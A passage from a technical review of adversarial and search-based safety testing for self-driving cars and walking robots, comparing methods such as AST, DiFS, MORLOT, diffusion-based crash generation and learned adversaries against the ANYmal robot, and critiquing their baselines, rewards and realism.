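Most published searches test simple driving programs. Warner and colleagues, from Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics, applied AST and DiFS to a commercial planner, the software that chooses a truck's path and speed. In the simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of the car's position. The errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation along the road of one metre plus 2% of the distance to the car, or two metres for a car 50 metres ahead.

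In Monte Carlo testing, a car controlled by a standard car-following formula collided in 40.1% of runs. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, so at 95% confidence its collision rate with this noise is below about 0.15%. The table shows the two search methods' results.

| | Monte Carlo | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000, after 4,500 for tuning | 1,000 |
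| Collisions in the 1,000 training runs | – | 87.7% | 2.4% |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Collisions in test runs | 0 | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability in testing | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |

Warner and colleagues emphasise that AST and DiFS each found failures in 300 runs, while Monte Carlo found none in 2,000. But those 300 runs followed 1,000 training runs for each method, and AST also used about 4,500 runs to compare 15 combinations of settings. Both methods still found failures faster than Monte Carlo. AST produced 877 collisions in its 1,000 training runs, so the first must have come by run 124. DiFS produced about 24 collisions in training, and its 1,300 runs took less than 17 hours of computing, compared with 26 hours for the Monte Carlo runs.

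The study compares the two methods only with noise drawn from p, so it is unclear how much learning contributed to their results. AST may choose position errors far larger than p usually produces, and large random errors might also have caused collisions. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) included a baseline of this kind in a simulated left turn across traffic. With four other cars, Monte Carlo testing produced collisions in 0.11% of runs. Choosing the other drivers' disturbances uniformly, without learning, raised this to 3.3%. The paper's own method reached 22.2%, which is 200 times the Monte Carlo rate but only about seven times the uniform one. The collisions it found were also much more probable than those found by uniform sampling.

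In the truck study, AST's collisions were far less likely under the noise model than those from DiFS, even though AST is designed to find the most likely failure. The log-probabilities differed by almost 1,400. Because these are natural logarithms, that difference is enormous, even if the runs differed somewhat in length. AST's collisions were less likely partly because its policy often added unnecessary position errors to the right before the leftward errors needed to cause a collision.

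DiFS produced only nine collisions in its test runs. Warner and colleagues attributed five to the planner and classified the other four as physically unavoidable, because preventing them would have required braking harder than the truck's limit of 7 m/s². This classification is debatable because, on average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so the truck might have avoided the crash by braking earlier. Warner and colleagues give no such breakdown for AST's collisions, so readers can't tell how many of those the planner could have prevented.

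The study does not estimate how often the truck would crash. Despite the phrase "importance sampling" in its title, it reports no importance weights. The collision rates of 94.6% and 3.1% describe how often each trained program causes a collision. DiFS's nine collisions are also not a representative sample of ordinary failures, because a generator that had fully learned its target would produce a collision every time, and this one did so in about one run in 32. Even a correctly weighted rate would apply only to the chosen noise, which Warner and colleagues set as an upper limit for a sensor specification rather than measured on real sensors.

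### When the advantage disappeared

The choice of baseline can make a search method appear to have an advantage it doesn't have. In 2023, Haq, Shin and Briand reported that their reinforcement learning program, MORLOT, outperformed random testing on TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. MORLOT controls a vehicle ahead of the car, a pedestrian and the weather, and tries to make the car break six rules, such as staying in its lane and not hitting other vehicles.

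Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found a setting in the code that changed how the program detected collisions. By default, random testing registered a collision only when the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. The simulator's collision sensors often detected contact when that distance was still slightly above zero, and those collisions counted for MORLOT but not for random testing. The table gives the average number of violations in 20 four-hour tests.

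| Route | MORLOT | Random, with collision sensors | Random, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Once both methods used the sensors, their results were statistically indistinguishable. Giamattei and colleagues traced MORLOT's poor performance to two design choices. First, it stores what it has learned in a table with a separate row for every exact combination of 19 measurements, such as positions and speeds. The same combination almost never occurs twice, so MORLOT can rarely use what it has learned. Second, it tries to break whichever unbroken rule currently offers the highest reward. After breaking the easy rules, it spent the rest of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects, which never happened in any test.

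They then redesigned the agent to use a neural network instead of the table, so it can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, and gave it the single goal of causing a collision with the vehicle in front. In the same four hours as random testing, including the time it spent learning, the new agent caused about twice as many collisions on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn.

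The agent did poorly on the left turn because of its reward, which Giamattei and colleagues had kept from the original study. At every step, the agent received one divided by the distance between the two vehicles. It also received a bonus of one million for a collision. Collisions were rare, so it learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the car under test and stay close. The distance shrank during training, but the vehicles didn't collide.

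Other rewards have worked better. In *DeepQTest*, Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning with random testing on Apollo, an industrial self-driving system, using four roads in four kinds of weather. They tried three rewards, based on time to collision, distance to obstacles, and sudden changes in acceleration. All three beat random testing, and the researchers recommend time to collision, which accounts for speed as well as distance.

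They report the difference as the probability that a run with their method has more collisions than a random run, counting ties as half. With time to collision, this probability was 0.784. A run with their method ends at its first collision, so it has at most one. If the random runs ended the same way, 0.784 means that the share of runs with a collision was about 57 percentage points higher with their method. This is a large improvement, but the comparison leaves out training, in which each model made 40,000 observations.

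### Duplicate failures

A program that produces hundreds of collisions may have found only one fault. Reinforcement learning encourages this repetition because the usual reward for a collision is the same whether it is the first of its kind or the two-hundredth. Once a policy has found a reliable way to cause a crash, it gets more reward by repeating that crash than by exploring, which researchers call mode collapse.

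For example, Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data, to 300 of AST's collisions with the truck. The sideways position errors followed nearly the same pattern in all of them. The errors along the road varied more, but the collisions still formed only three groups. The 94.6% collision rate therefore measures how reliably the policy reproduces a few kinds of collision. DiFS collided about a thirtieth as often, but Warner and colleagues found its failures more diverse.

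The redesigned agent in the replication study behaved similarly. On the straight road and the right turn, it learned to drive the front vehicle into roadside obstacles, leaving its rear in the lane, where the car under test hit it. Random testing also showed that TransFuser often failed to avoid a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane, and causing twice as many of these collisions does not mean finding twice as many faults.

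Scoring can also produce duplicates. In MORLOT's tests on the left turn, the average of 16.35 violations included 9.6 collisions with the vehicle in front and 5.85 lane departures. Giamattei and colleagues observed that most of these collisions came with a lane departure, so a single event often counted as two violations.

For an engineer, the useful measure is the number of runs per distinct fault. If one repair to the planner would eliminate 280 collisions, the 279 found after the first added little, except perhaps as a check on the repair. The number of collisions also doesn't show whether a second fault exists. A policy that crashes the truck the same way every time may never try the scenarios that would reveal one.

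Testers have several ways to count distinct failures, but none is fully reliable. Haq and colleagues originally counted how many of the six rules a program had broken at least once. This ignores repeated failures, but it also treats two different kinds of collision as one. Lu and colleagues compare short sequences of events, using six snapshots over three seconds and 11 properties such as the car's manoeuvre and the distance to a pedestrian. Some versions of AST add a reward for failures that differ from earlier ones. All of these methods compare what happened on the road, but developers need to know the cause inside the software to repair it. Two similar crashes can have different causes, and a black-box tester may not find out until the developer repairs one and the other remains.

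### What makes a search win

The competition results suggest that search has an advantage over random testing when failures are rare, but only if the score is informative. In the gear rules, the score stays at fixed levels, such as 0.5, until the transmission changes gear at the wrong moment. Until then, small changes to the throttle don't change the score, so it can't guide the search. With freely shaped inputs, GPT-5 mini never broke two of the four gear rules in any trial. FReaK, a program that learns an approximate model of the car and searches that instead, broke the same two rules in an average of 8.7 and 2.4 runs.

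A score can also hide progress when a rule combines quantities on different scales. One transmission rule states that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. Breaking it requires keeping the engine slow and the car fast. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,500 and the car at 40. The car exceeds its limit by 5, but the engine exceeds its limit by 500, so the rule's condition is not met and the rule holds. The score is the larger of 500 and −5, and it would still be 500 if the car had reached only 20. ForeSee, another competition entrant, avoids this by choosing which part of the rule to score with a number and treating the rest as true or false.

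Each added variable multiplies the number of possible situations. In the left-turn study, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer described each car with 900 possible states, which gives 810,000 combinations for two cars and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for five. They could calculate the probability of a collision for every combination with two cars, but not with five. They therefore solved the problem separately for each pairing of the tested car with another car, and trained a neural network to combine the answers. Four other drivers with seven possible actions each also have 2,401 combinations of actions per step. Allowing only one driver to deviate at a time cut this to 28, but it misses any crash that requires two drivers to misbehave at once.

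A search can succeed even with many variables. The five-car problem in the competition has 40 inputs when the tester sets the throttle and brake for 20 intervals, yet CRLFal broke most of the problem's rules within 15 runs. Holding full throttle throughout is a simple strategy, even though it involves many inputs. The difficulty depends on how many variables the search has to get right independently, which a tester seldom knows in advance.

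For an unfamiliar system, it is therefore sensible to start with a few hundred random runs, some from the nominal distribution and some with exaggerated disturbances. These runs find the common failures with little effort, and their scores show whether a search would have anything to guide it. DiFS and Ψ-TaLiRo already begin with a sampled batch, though for other reasons. If the batch contains no failures but the scores vary smoothly, a search is likely to be worth training. If nearly all the scores are the same, it is better to design a new score first, since no order of testing is best for every unknown system.

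## Are generated critical scenarios realistic enough to count?

A generated crash is evidence of a fault in a self-driving car only if a competent driver could have avoided it. Many generated crashes fail this test. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, found that a model of a careful driver avoided only 7% of the collisions from one well-known generator, compared with 89% of those from their own generator. Generators also rarely give the probability of a scenario occurring in ordinary traffic, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

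### Ways to build a dangerous scene

A tester can start from a real crash, reconstruct the vehicles' movements from video or written records, replace one of the drivers with the system under test, and vary the speeds and distances.

Another method starts with a recording of ordinary traffic and alters one vehicle's path until it conflicts with the car under test. AdvSim (2021) works this way. A real vehicle may be unable to follow the altered path, so a later program, KING, added limits based on vehicle physics, according to *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026).

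STRIVE (2022) searches the latent space of a learned traffic model. The model is a neural network trained to compress the movements of all the vehicles in a scene into a short list of numbers, and to expand such a list back into traffic. STRIVE adjusts the numbers until the expanded scene contains a crash. Most scenes stay plausible because the network was trained only on real traffic, but the search can still reach lists of numbers unlike any that real traffic produces.

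Many recent generators use guided diffusion, in which a diffusion model trained on ordinary traffic generates the scene and the program nudges each denoising step towards a collision. *RiskFlow* (2026) warns that strong nudges can cause jittery paths, abnormal acceleration and driving off the road. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) limits these problems by nudging the scene towards a collision only when the two vehicles are within a set distance of each other.

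### A diffusion method step by step

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, nudge only a few vehicles and penalise departures from normal traffic. Their method works as follows:

1. Simulate the scene normally and find the vehicles that most often come close to colliding with others.
2. Use a small language model to remove unsuitable candidates, such as parked cars and vehicles whose routes never meet that of the car under test.
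3. Sketch a rough chain of events, in which a distant vehicle may disturb a nearer one, which then gets in the way of the car under test.
4. Start the diffusion model from random noise. Partway through the denoising, blend the half-formed scene with the sketch.
5. At each step, nudge every vehicle towards staying on the road and obeying traffic rules, and nudge the chosen vehicles towards the collision as well.
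6. Run the scene with the car under test, and generate the other vehicles' next movements as the car responds.

In the underlying theory, the program minimises the average of

danger cost + λ ∫ ½ |u/g|² dt,

where the danger cost is low when a scene is close to failure, u is the nudge, g is the amount of noise at that step, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The average of the integral equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, of the nudged traffic from the model's normal traffic. A larger λ therefore keeps the traffic closer to normal but produces fewer collisions.

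No method can avoid this trade-off entirely. If a share ε of normal scenes end in a crash and the generator raises that share to c, a general inequality from information theory gives

D ≥ c ln(c/ε) + (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/(1 − ε)].

If one normal scene in a million ends in a crash, raising the crash rate to 10% requires a D of at least 1.1, and raising it to 90% requires at least 12.1. A generator reaches the minimum for its crash rate only if it chooses among crashes in proportion to their normal probability. A larger D means it produces stranger traffic than that crash rate requires.

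Guo and colleagues switched parts of the guidance on and off but did not test different values of λ. Their realism score compares statistics of the vehicles' movements with those of recorded traffic, and higher is better.

| Guidance | Runs with a collision | Realism score | Runs with a vehicle off the road | Relative speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road and traffic rules only | 3.6% | 0.765 | 0.19% | 3.7 m/s |
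| Collision only | 87.9% | 0.729 | 1.44% | 17.0 m/s |
| Both | 51.4% | 0.746 | 0.10% | 2.1 m/s |
| Both, with the sketch blended in | 57.1% | 0.785 | 0.31% | 6.6 m/s |

Without the rules, the other vehicles hit the car more often and much harder. The realism score fell only slightly, perhaps because a few seconds of strange driving by one vehicle have little effect on the overall statistics. In the main comparison, the full method caused collisions in 60.3% of runs and had a realism score of 0.743, while STRIVE caused collisions in 51.3% and scored 0.612.

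Guo and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these scenes, although the method could in principle supply them. At each denoising step, the program can calculate how likely the result was with and without the nudge. Multiplying the ratios of these likelihoods across all steps would give an importance weight for reweighting the crashes. Blending in the sketch would complicate the calculation, because the penalty formula does not cover it.

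### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The main objection to adversarial traffic is that a vehicle free to drive into the car under test can always hit it. The tester learns nothing about how well the car drives if another vehicle rams it while it waits at a red light. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2023), Hao, Cui and colleagues found that generators that ignore naturalness may produce head-on and even rear-to-rear collisions. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the field, one method counted every collision as critical, including some that were the pedestrian's fault.

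A generated collision can be unrealistic even when every vehicle moves plausibly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How corner is a corner case?*, tested a standard rule-based driver in 1,440 generated highway scenes. It was in 51 collisions, and each time it was hit from behind by a vehicle that was replaying a fixed path and could not brake to avoid it. The same thing happened in one of 96 scenes that used recorded traffic, because the recorded vehicle behind had been reacting to a human driver who moved differently.

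One reply is to limit how unlikely the adversary's behaviour may be. Hao and colleagues reward it for resembling a model of human driving learned from recordings. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), aims for the distribution

q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(−J(y)/τ),

where y is the other vehicle's path, p(y) is its probability under a model of normal traffic, and J(y) is the reward the car under test earns when it meets that path. J is low when the car crashes, stalls or leaves its route. A small τ favours the paths that do the most damage, while a large τ keeps the traffic close to normal.

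However, excluding unlikely scenarios does not show whether the car being tested could have avoided the crash. In ordinary traffic, drivers sometimes run into stationary cars, which can do nothing to prevent it. A very unlikely manoeuvre may still reveal a real fault if the car being tested had plenty of time to respond.

### Could a competent driver have avoided it?

The simplest avoidability tests check whether the car had enough room or a clear enough view. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use language models to write crash scenarios. They call a collision avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least five metres of space to one side, or a clear distance ahead greater than

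v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where v is its speed in metres per second. At 20 m/s, this is about 32 metres. The share of avoidable collisions was 39.8% under one rule for the car's speed and 80.3% under another. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the result weak evidence. As written, the test also counts being hit from behind on an open road as avoidable, since the road ahead is clear.

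*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead requires both the camera and the laser scanner to have detected the other road user for 2.7 of the last three seconds. This requirement is reasonable at the study's speed of 3 m/s, but at motorway speed a car may not be able to stop in that time.

Xiao and colleagues replay each crash with a different driver. The adversary repeats its path exactly, and the tested car follows its original route, but its speed is now set by the model of a careful and competent driver in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. If the model brakes in time, they attribute the original crash to the system under test. The table gives the share of each generator's crashes avoided under the regulation's model, a Japanese driver model, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances.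 The last column gives the share of time steps in which the adversary exceeded limits on acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

| Generator | UN model | Japanese model | RSS | Time steps beyond physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim (guided diffusion) | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT (rule-based interception) | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
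| CARS (Xiao and colleagues) | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

STRIVE's 51% collision rate in Guo and colleagues' test therefore looks much less impressive. If 7.3% of those collisions were attributable too, fewer than 4% of the runs would have produced an attributable crash.

CARS first trains a diffusion model on recorded traffic, then uses reinforcement learning to make one vehicle at a time close in on the car being tested. The published reward includes progress towards that car and a bonus for a collision, but no term for attribution. The high attribution rate seems to come from long, physically possible approaches, which give a careful driver time to react.

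The replay can undercount or overcount avoidable crashes. The reference driver can only brake, so the replay may treat a crash as unavoidable when steering would have prevented it. This may partly explain why the attribution rate fell to 57.5% at German roundabouts. The adversary could respond to the original car, but in the replay it can't adjust when the reference driver slows down, which makes some crashes look easier to avoid than they were.

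The verdict also depends on which driver model is used as the reference. All three models avoided 73.8% of the CARS crashes and none avoided 2.2%, but they disagreed on the remaining 24%. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) also found that its results depended strongly on the driver model. Attribution is also different from legal blame, because a careful driver can often avoid a crash that someone else's illegal manoeuvre would have caused. CARS measures realism by physical limits and assigns its scenarios no probabilities, so the 88.7% describes the quality of its crashes, not how often the car would have them.

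### Scenarios from crash records

Scenarios based on crash records resemble something that has happened at least once. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) reconstructed 143 crashes between passenger cars in China and concentrated on rear-end crashes, the most common type. Each scenario specifies the speeds of the two cars, the distance between them, and the front car's braking. Combining values from the recorded ranges gave 60,480 scenarios for testing Baidu's Apollo driving software.

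Zhou's search program changes one of these numbers at random, moves to a nearby untested scenario, and usually keeps the change if the cars come closer to colliding. It sometimes accepts a safer scenario to avoid getting stuck. Within 11,000 tests, it found 96.8% of the known crash scenarios, while random testing found 25.1%.

The "known" scenarios, however, are only those that at least one of the study's four methods found. Random testing crashed in 4.37% of its runs, which suggests that the full set contains about 2,640 crash scenarios. The reported percentages imply that the four methods together found about 1,920, so the search program's true coverage was probably closer to 70%. The program still found almost four times as many crash scenarios as random testing did.

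In this study, a scenario counts as realistic if each value lies within the range seen in real crashes, but the combination of values may never have occurred. In the harshest combination, the car is closing at 11 m/s on a braking vehicle 13.5 metres ahead. After a half-second delay, it would need to brake at about 11 m/s², which is more than a normal car can manage. Zhou does not separate such crashes from avoidable ones.

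Zhou's scenarios carry no probability, and crash records alone could not supply one. They show how common a scenario x is among human crashes, whereas a crash rate requires p(x), its frequency in ordinary driving. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x) = P(x | human crash) × P(human crash) / P(human crash | x).

The tester would therefore need to know how often humans crash in each scenario, which requires data on all the times they did not.

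*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, which also tries to reproduce how drivers behave just before impact. A vision-language model picks a vehicle in an ordinary recorded scene that could plausibly create a hazard. CrashSim then retrieves a similar crash or near-crash from a small library of reconstructions and copies the other driver's sequence of movements into the new scene. These movements, and the times when the driver noticed the danger and began to brake, guide a diffusion model.

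Peng and colleagues measure realism partly by how people react. The emergency response takes up 32% of the crash sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's, and 12% in CrashSim's without its library. In two earlier generators, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating towards the car.

About 9% of CrashSim's crashes would have to change category to match the mix of crash types in US statistics, compared with 28% without the vision-language model. Some of this agreement is built in, because CrashSim uses crash-type statistics to choose its scenarios.

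nuCrash is a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes built with CrashSim. Five driving programs performed almost equally in ordinary scenes, but on nuCrash the gap between best and worst grew from 0.08 to 0.58 on a normalised scale. This makes nuCrash useful for comparing programs. However, matching the mix of crash types doesn't show how many miles of ordinary driving lie between crashes, so a program's crash rate on nuCrash is not its crash rate on the road.

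### How extreme is a scene?

Liu and colleagues come closest to attaching a probability to critical scenarios. They measure danger by post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. Times of one second or less were more common in heavier traffic, occurring in 32% of recorded highway scenes with three to five vehicles and 61% of those with nine or more.

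Their program learns the distribution of the smallest gap, F, given the first second of a scene. A request for percentile r then becomes a target gap of

F⁻¹(1 − r).

At r = 0.9, for example, only a tenth of the natural continuations of that scene would have a smaller gap. A diffusion model generates the traffic, and the program nudges the model's last steps towards the target. The result was within five percentage points of the target in 1,422 of 1,440 cases, compared with only a quarter of cases without the nudging. To check realism, Liu and colleagues compared the vehicles' speeds and accelerations with recordings. Harsh braking took up 0.18% of vehicle time in the generated traffic and 0.12% in real traffic.

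By definition, natural scenes are spread evenly over the percentiles. Liu and colleagues point out that a tester could therefore estimate the natural failure rate by averaging the failure rates at different percentiles, if the generated scenes resemble natural ones at each level. The estimate depends heavily on that condition. In their own test, the simple average over five percentiles was as high as 3.5% of scenes with a collision, or about one collision every five or six kilometres, because the vehicles behind could not brake.

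The percentiles would also have to be far more precise. If a crash happens in one scene in a million, the relevant scenes lie above the 99.9999th percentile, but the highest percentile requested in the test was the 90th.

### Generated crashes as training material

Generated scenes can be useful for training without an estimate of how likely they are. Guo and colleagues retrained a rule-based driver on the crashes their method had caused, then generated new ones against the improved driver. They plan to intensify the attacks as the driver improves. The driver's failure rate on scenes it had not trained on fell by 30% to 37.5%.

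ADV-0 also updates the adversary as the driver learns. Across six learning algorithms and five test environments, drivers trained with it crashed in an average of 24.0% of runs, compared with 32.0% for drivers trained only on recorded traffic. The improvement carried over to real recordings of rare, dangerous situations, where near-misses fell from 90% to 63% when the surrounding traffic could react. These rates are for difficult test sets, and ADV-0 does not convert them into a rate for ordinary driving.

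The ADV-0 paper also proves a lower bound on real-world performance, but it is too loose to be useful here. The bound subtracts a penalty proportional to √D, where D is the adversary's divergence from normal traffic. With a standard discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is about 140√D times the largest possible value, so the bound gives no information once D exceeds about 0.0002. In the earlier example, raising the crash share to just 10% required a D of at least 1.1.

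### Failures that human crashes leave out

Scenarios built from human crashes may miss the mistakes that only machines make. If humans never crash in a certain situation, it never appears in crash records, even if a self-driving car fails there every time. The fault that trapped Autoware in a small roundabout is an example. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* adds that a self-driving car can have no more collisions than a skilled human in a category of scenarios and still crash in some that the human would handle safely.

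*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) starts from US government records of crashes involving automated vehicles. These records include circumstances that standard test templates omit, such as roadworks. A language model rewrites each written account as a scenario that a simulator can run.

Turning crash reports into test scenarios loses much of what is specific to automated driving. Of 2,295 crashes, 1,911 had a readable account, and only 235 remained after Parashar and Fan limited both vehicles to driving straight or turning. The language model also replaces crashes in which another driver rear-ended the automated vehicle. That avoids blaming the car for someone else's mistake, but it could also hide any tendency the car has to brake without reason. The driver under test was a simple car-following formula,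 which can't reproduce a crash caused by another system's cameras or software.

Search methods such as AST and DiFS avoid part of this problem because they look for failures of the tested system itself, whether or not a human would fail in the same situation. But they search only the kinds of disturbance the tester thought to include.

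## What has adversarial testing found in legged robots?

Adversarial testing has found that small, well-timed disturbances can topple walking robots that withstand a thousand trials of random pushing. How often such falls would happen in ordinary use has not been established, because there is no agreed nominal distribution of the disturbances a walking robot encounters.

In most of these tests, failure means a fall. A car stays upright if it briefly misjudges its position, but a walking robot has to keep correcting its balance. Sensor errors and awkward commands can therefore make it fall, just as a push can, and testers use all three as disturbances.

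*A Survey of Legged Robotics in Non-Inertial Environments* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots on moving surfaces such as ship decks and trains. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot drifts noticeably on a ship in mild seas, even when it is only stepping in place. Most researchers who test robots on moving floors choose the motion themselves, and researchers have not agreed on what "stable" means on such surfaces.

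### A learned adversary

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their adversary is a neural network that receives the same measurements as the robot's controller and chooses a new disturbance at every control step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to maximise the average of

Σ γᵗ (rₜ − 1) − λ Π ‖θᵢ‖∞,

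where the sum runs over the time steps until the robot fails, and γ is a discount factor. The −1 penalises every step that the robot survives, so the adversary does best by causing a fall quickly. The term rₜ gives partial credit for instability:

rₜ = c₁g + c₂(ωₓ² + ωᵧ²) + c₃ Σ max(0, |τⱼ|/τⱼ,lim − 1).

Here g is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips over, ωₓ and ωᵧ are its body's roll and pitch speeds, and the last sum measures how far the joint torques exceed their limits. This term serves as a robustness score because it distinguishes a stumble from a steady walk.

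Without the final term of the objective, the adversary tends to flip between the largest positive and largest negative disturbance, which real sensor errors rarely do. The θᵢ are the weights of the network's layers, and the product of their norms limits how much a small change in the input can change the output. A larger λ therefore makes the disturbances smoother.

Adaptive stress testing rewards an adversary for choosing likely disturbances, but that requires a probability distribution over disturbances. Shi and colleagues instead used field experience to limit how large each disturbance can be and how fast it can change. Within those limits, the adversary is penalized for sequences that are not smooth, but not otherwise for improbable ones.

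They also tried training an adversary on the controller's reward with the sign reversed. That adversary never made the robot fall. A fall ends the run with a reward of zero, whereas a robot that walks badly keeps collecting penalties, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly without falling.

### Random pushes and human testers

The first target was a simple controller that cannot sense the terrain. In simulation, it walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. For comparison, Shi and colleagues ran four standard tests with the same force limits:

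- a constant push of random size and direction
- a random push that changed every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength whose direction changed at random every two seconds
- a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds.

None of the four tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the trained adversary succeeded every time. At 95% confidence, 1,000 trials without a fall rule out a fall rate above about 0.3% for pushes drawn in the same way. This is compatible with the adversary's success because the limit doesn't apply to pushes that respond to the robot's every step. The results also don't provide an acceleration factor, because the adversary's success rate doesn't count the runs used to train it.

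A contest with human testers suggests that the adversary's advantage did not come mainly from changing the force more often than the standard tests did. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could push it with up to 100 newtons and override its sideways speed and turning rate. Only three made it fall, and their successful attacks took an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to five changes a second and given no joint measurements, which the volunteers also lacked, took 1.38 seconds.

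The contest shows that a short session of manual testing can easily miss a serious weakness. With practice, people might do as well as the adversary, which had trained beforehand.

Training a controller with random disturbances (domain randomisation) did not remove the problem either. A controller trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but learned pushes within that limit still toppled it. The attack method also worked in simulation on a different robot, the Unitree A1, whose controller plans its movements with a physical model instead of a neural network.

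### Small disturbances in combination

The second target was much harder to topple. It was a controller that team CERBERUS used to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government competition for robots in caves and tunnels. The controller senses the terrain, and its developers had trained it to cope with sensor noise and pushes. The table shows how far the adversary could go.

| Disturbance | Limit |
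|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards or sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its orientation | ±3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 newtons |

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to rise from zero to its limit.

Shi and colleagues trained separate adversaries for commands, orientation errors and forces, and none of them caused a fall. Combining any two kinds of disturbance, or all three, did cause a fall, so testing each kind separately would have missed these failures.

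In simulation, the adversary also used the terrain. On stairs, it turned the robot towards an edge before making it fall, but on flat ground it attacked without turning the robot first.

For the hardware test, Shi and colleagues used only commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately on a real robot. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the attack toppled the robot in simulation and made the real one lose its balance. They stopped the real robot just before it hit the ground to avoid damage. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, both robots stayed up.

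Shi and colleagues got the 2° result by shrinking an attack designed for 3°. An adversary trained from the start with a 2° limit might find a different sequence that works, so the result does not show that 2° is a safe limit.

They consider the risk in ordinary operation non-negligible because the robot's orientation estimate was off by up to almost 3° when it walked on a flat indoor floor. Errors tend to be larger on rough or slippery ground. This suggests that the simulated errors are realistic in size, but doesn't show that their timing is realistic. The adversary chooses each error based on the robot's current movement and coordinates it with a badly timed command. Real errors and commands may occasionally combine in this way, but nobody has measured how often.

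### What a failed second attack shows

Shi and colleagues then continued training the competition controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. They trained new adversaries against the improved controller, but these failed even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator disturbed it further. Across four kinds of terrain, the improved controller's average error in following speed commands differed from the original's by no more than 0.008 m/s.

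This is good evidence that the controller had overcome the weakness that the first adversary exploited, but much weaker evidence that no other weakness remains, because a new adversary could miss one. The adversary with the reversed reward did so, whereas one with a better reward caused falls.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a simple controller only on pushes from roughly in front or behind, which left it vulnerable on both sides. The first adversary found the weakness on one side. After further training against that adversary, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second adversary could still easily topple it from the other side. Each adversary training run tends to settle on one strategy, so a tester needs several runs with different starting points or rewards. By changing the reward, they also found attacks that made the robot hit its own leg or overload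 a knee motor.

Testers can also plant weaknesses like this to check their tools. If an adversary finds 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, its failure to find a real one is stronger evidence that none exists than if it had found only five. The check covers only weaknesses similar to the planted ones. The new adversaries did not alter the competition controller's 208 terrain-height measurements, so their failure is not evidence about how the controller handles errors in those measurements.

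A controller that survives one round of attacks may fail in the next. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents took turns revising attacks on a humanoid robot and defences against them. The attacks sabotaged the robot through methods such as false sensor readings and injected motor commands, and 30 of 40 stopped an undefended robot from completing its mission. One defence rejected large tilt readings, so a later attack introduced a drift small enough to pass the filter.

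Defended robots reached their goal in only 11 of 90 trials against the 30 attacks that had succeeded on an undefended robot. They reached it in only 14 of 30 trials against the other ten attacks, which had not harmed the undefended robot. Some of this may be chance, but it suggests that a defence can itself cause failures.

### Hitting a humanoid with a measured blow

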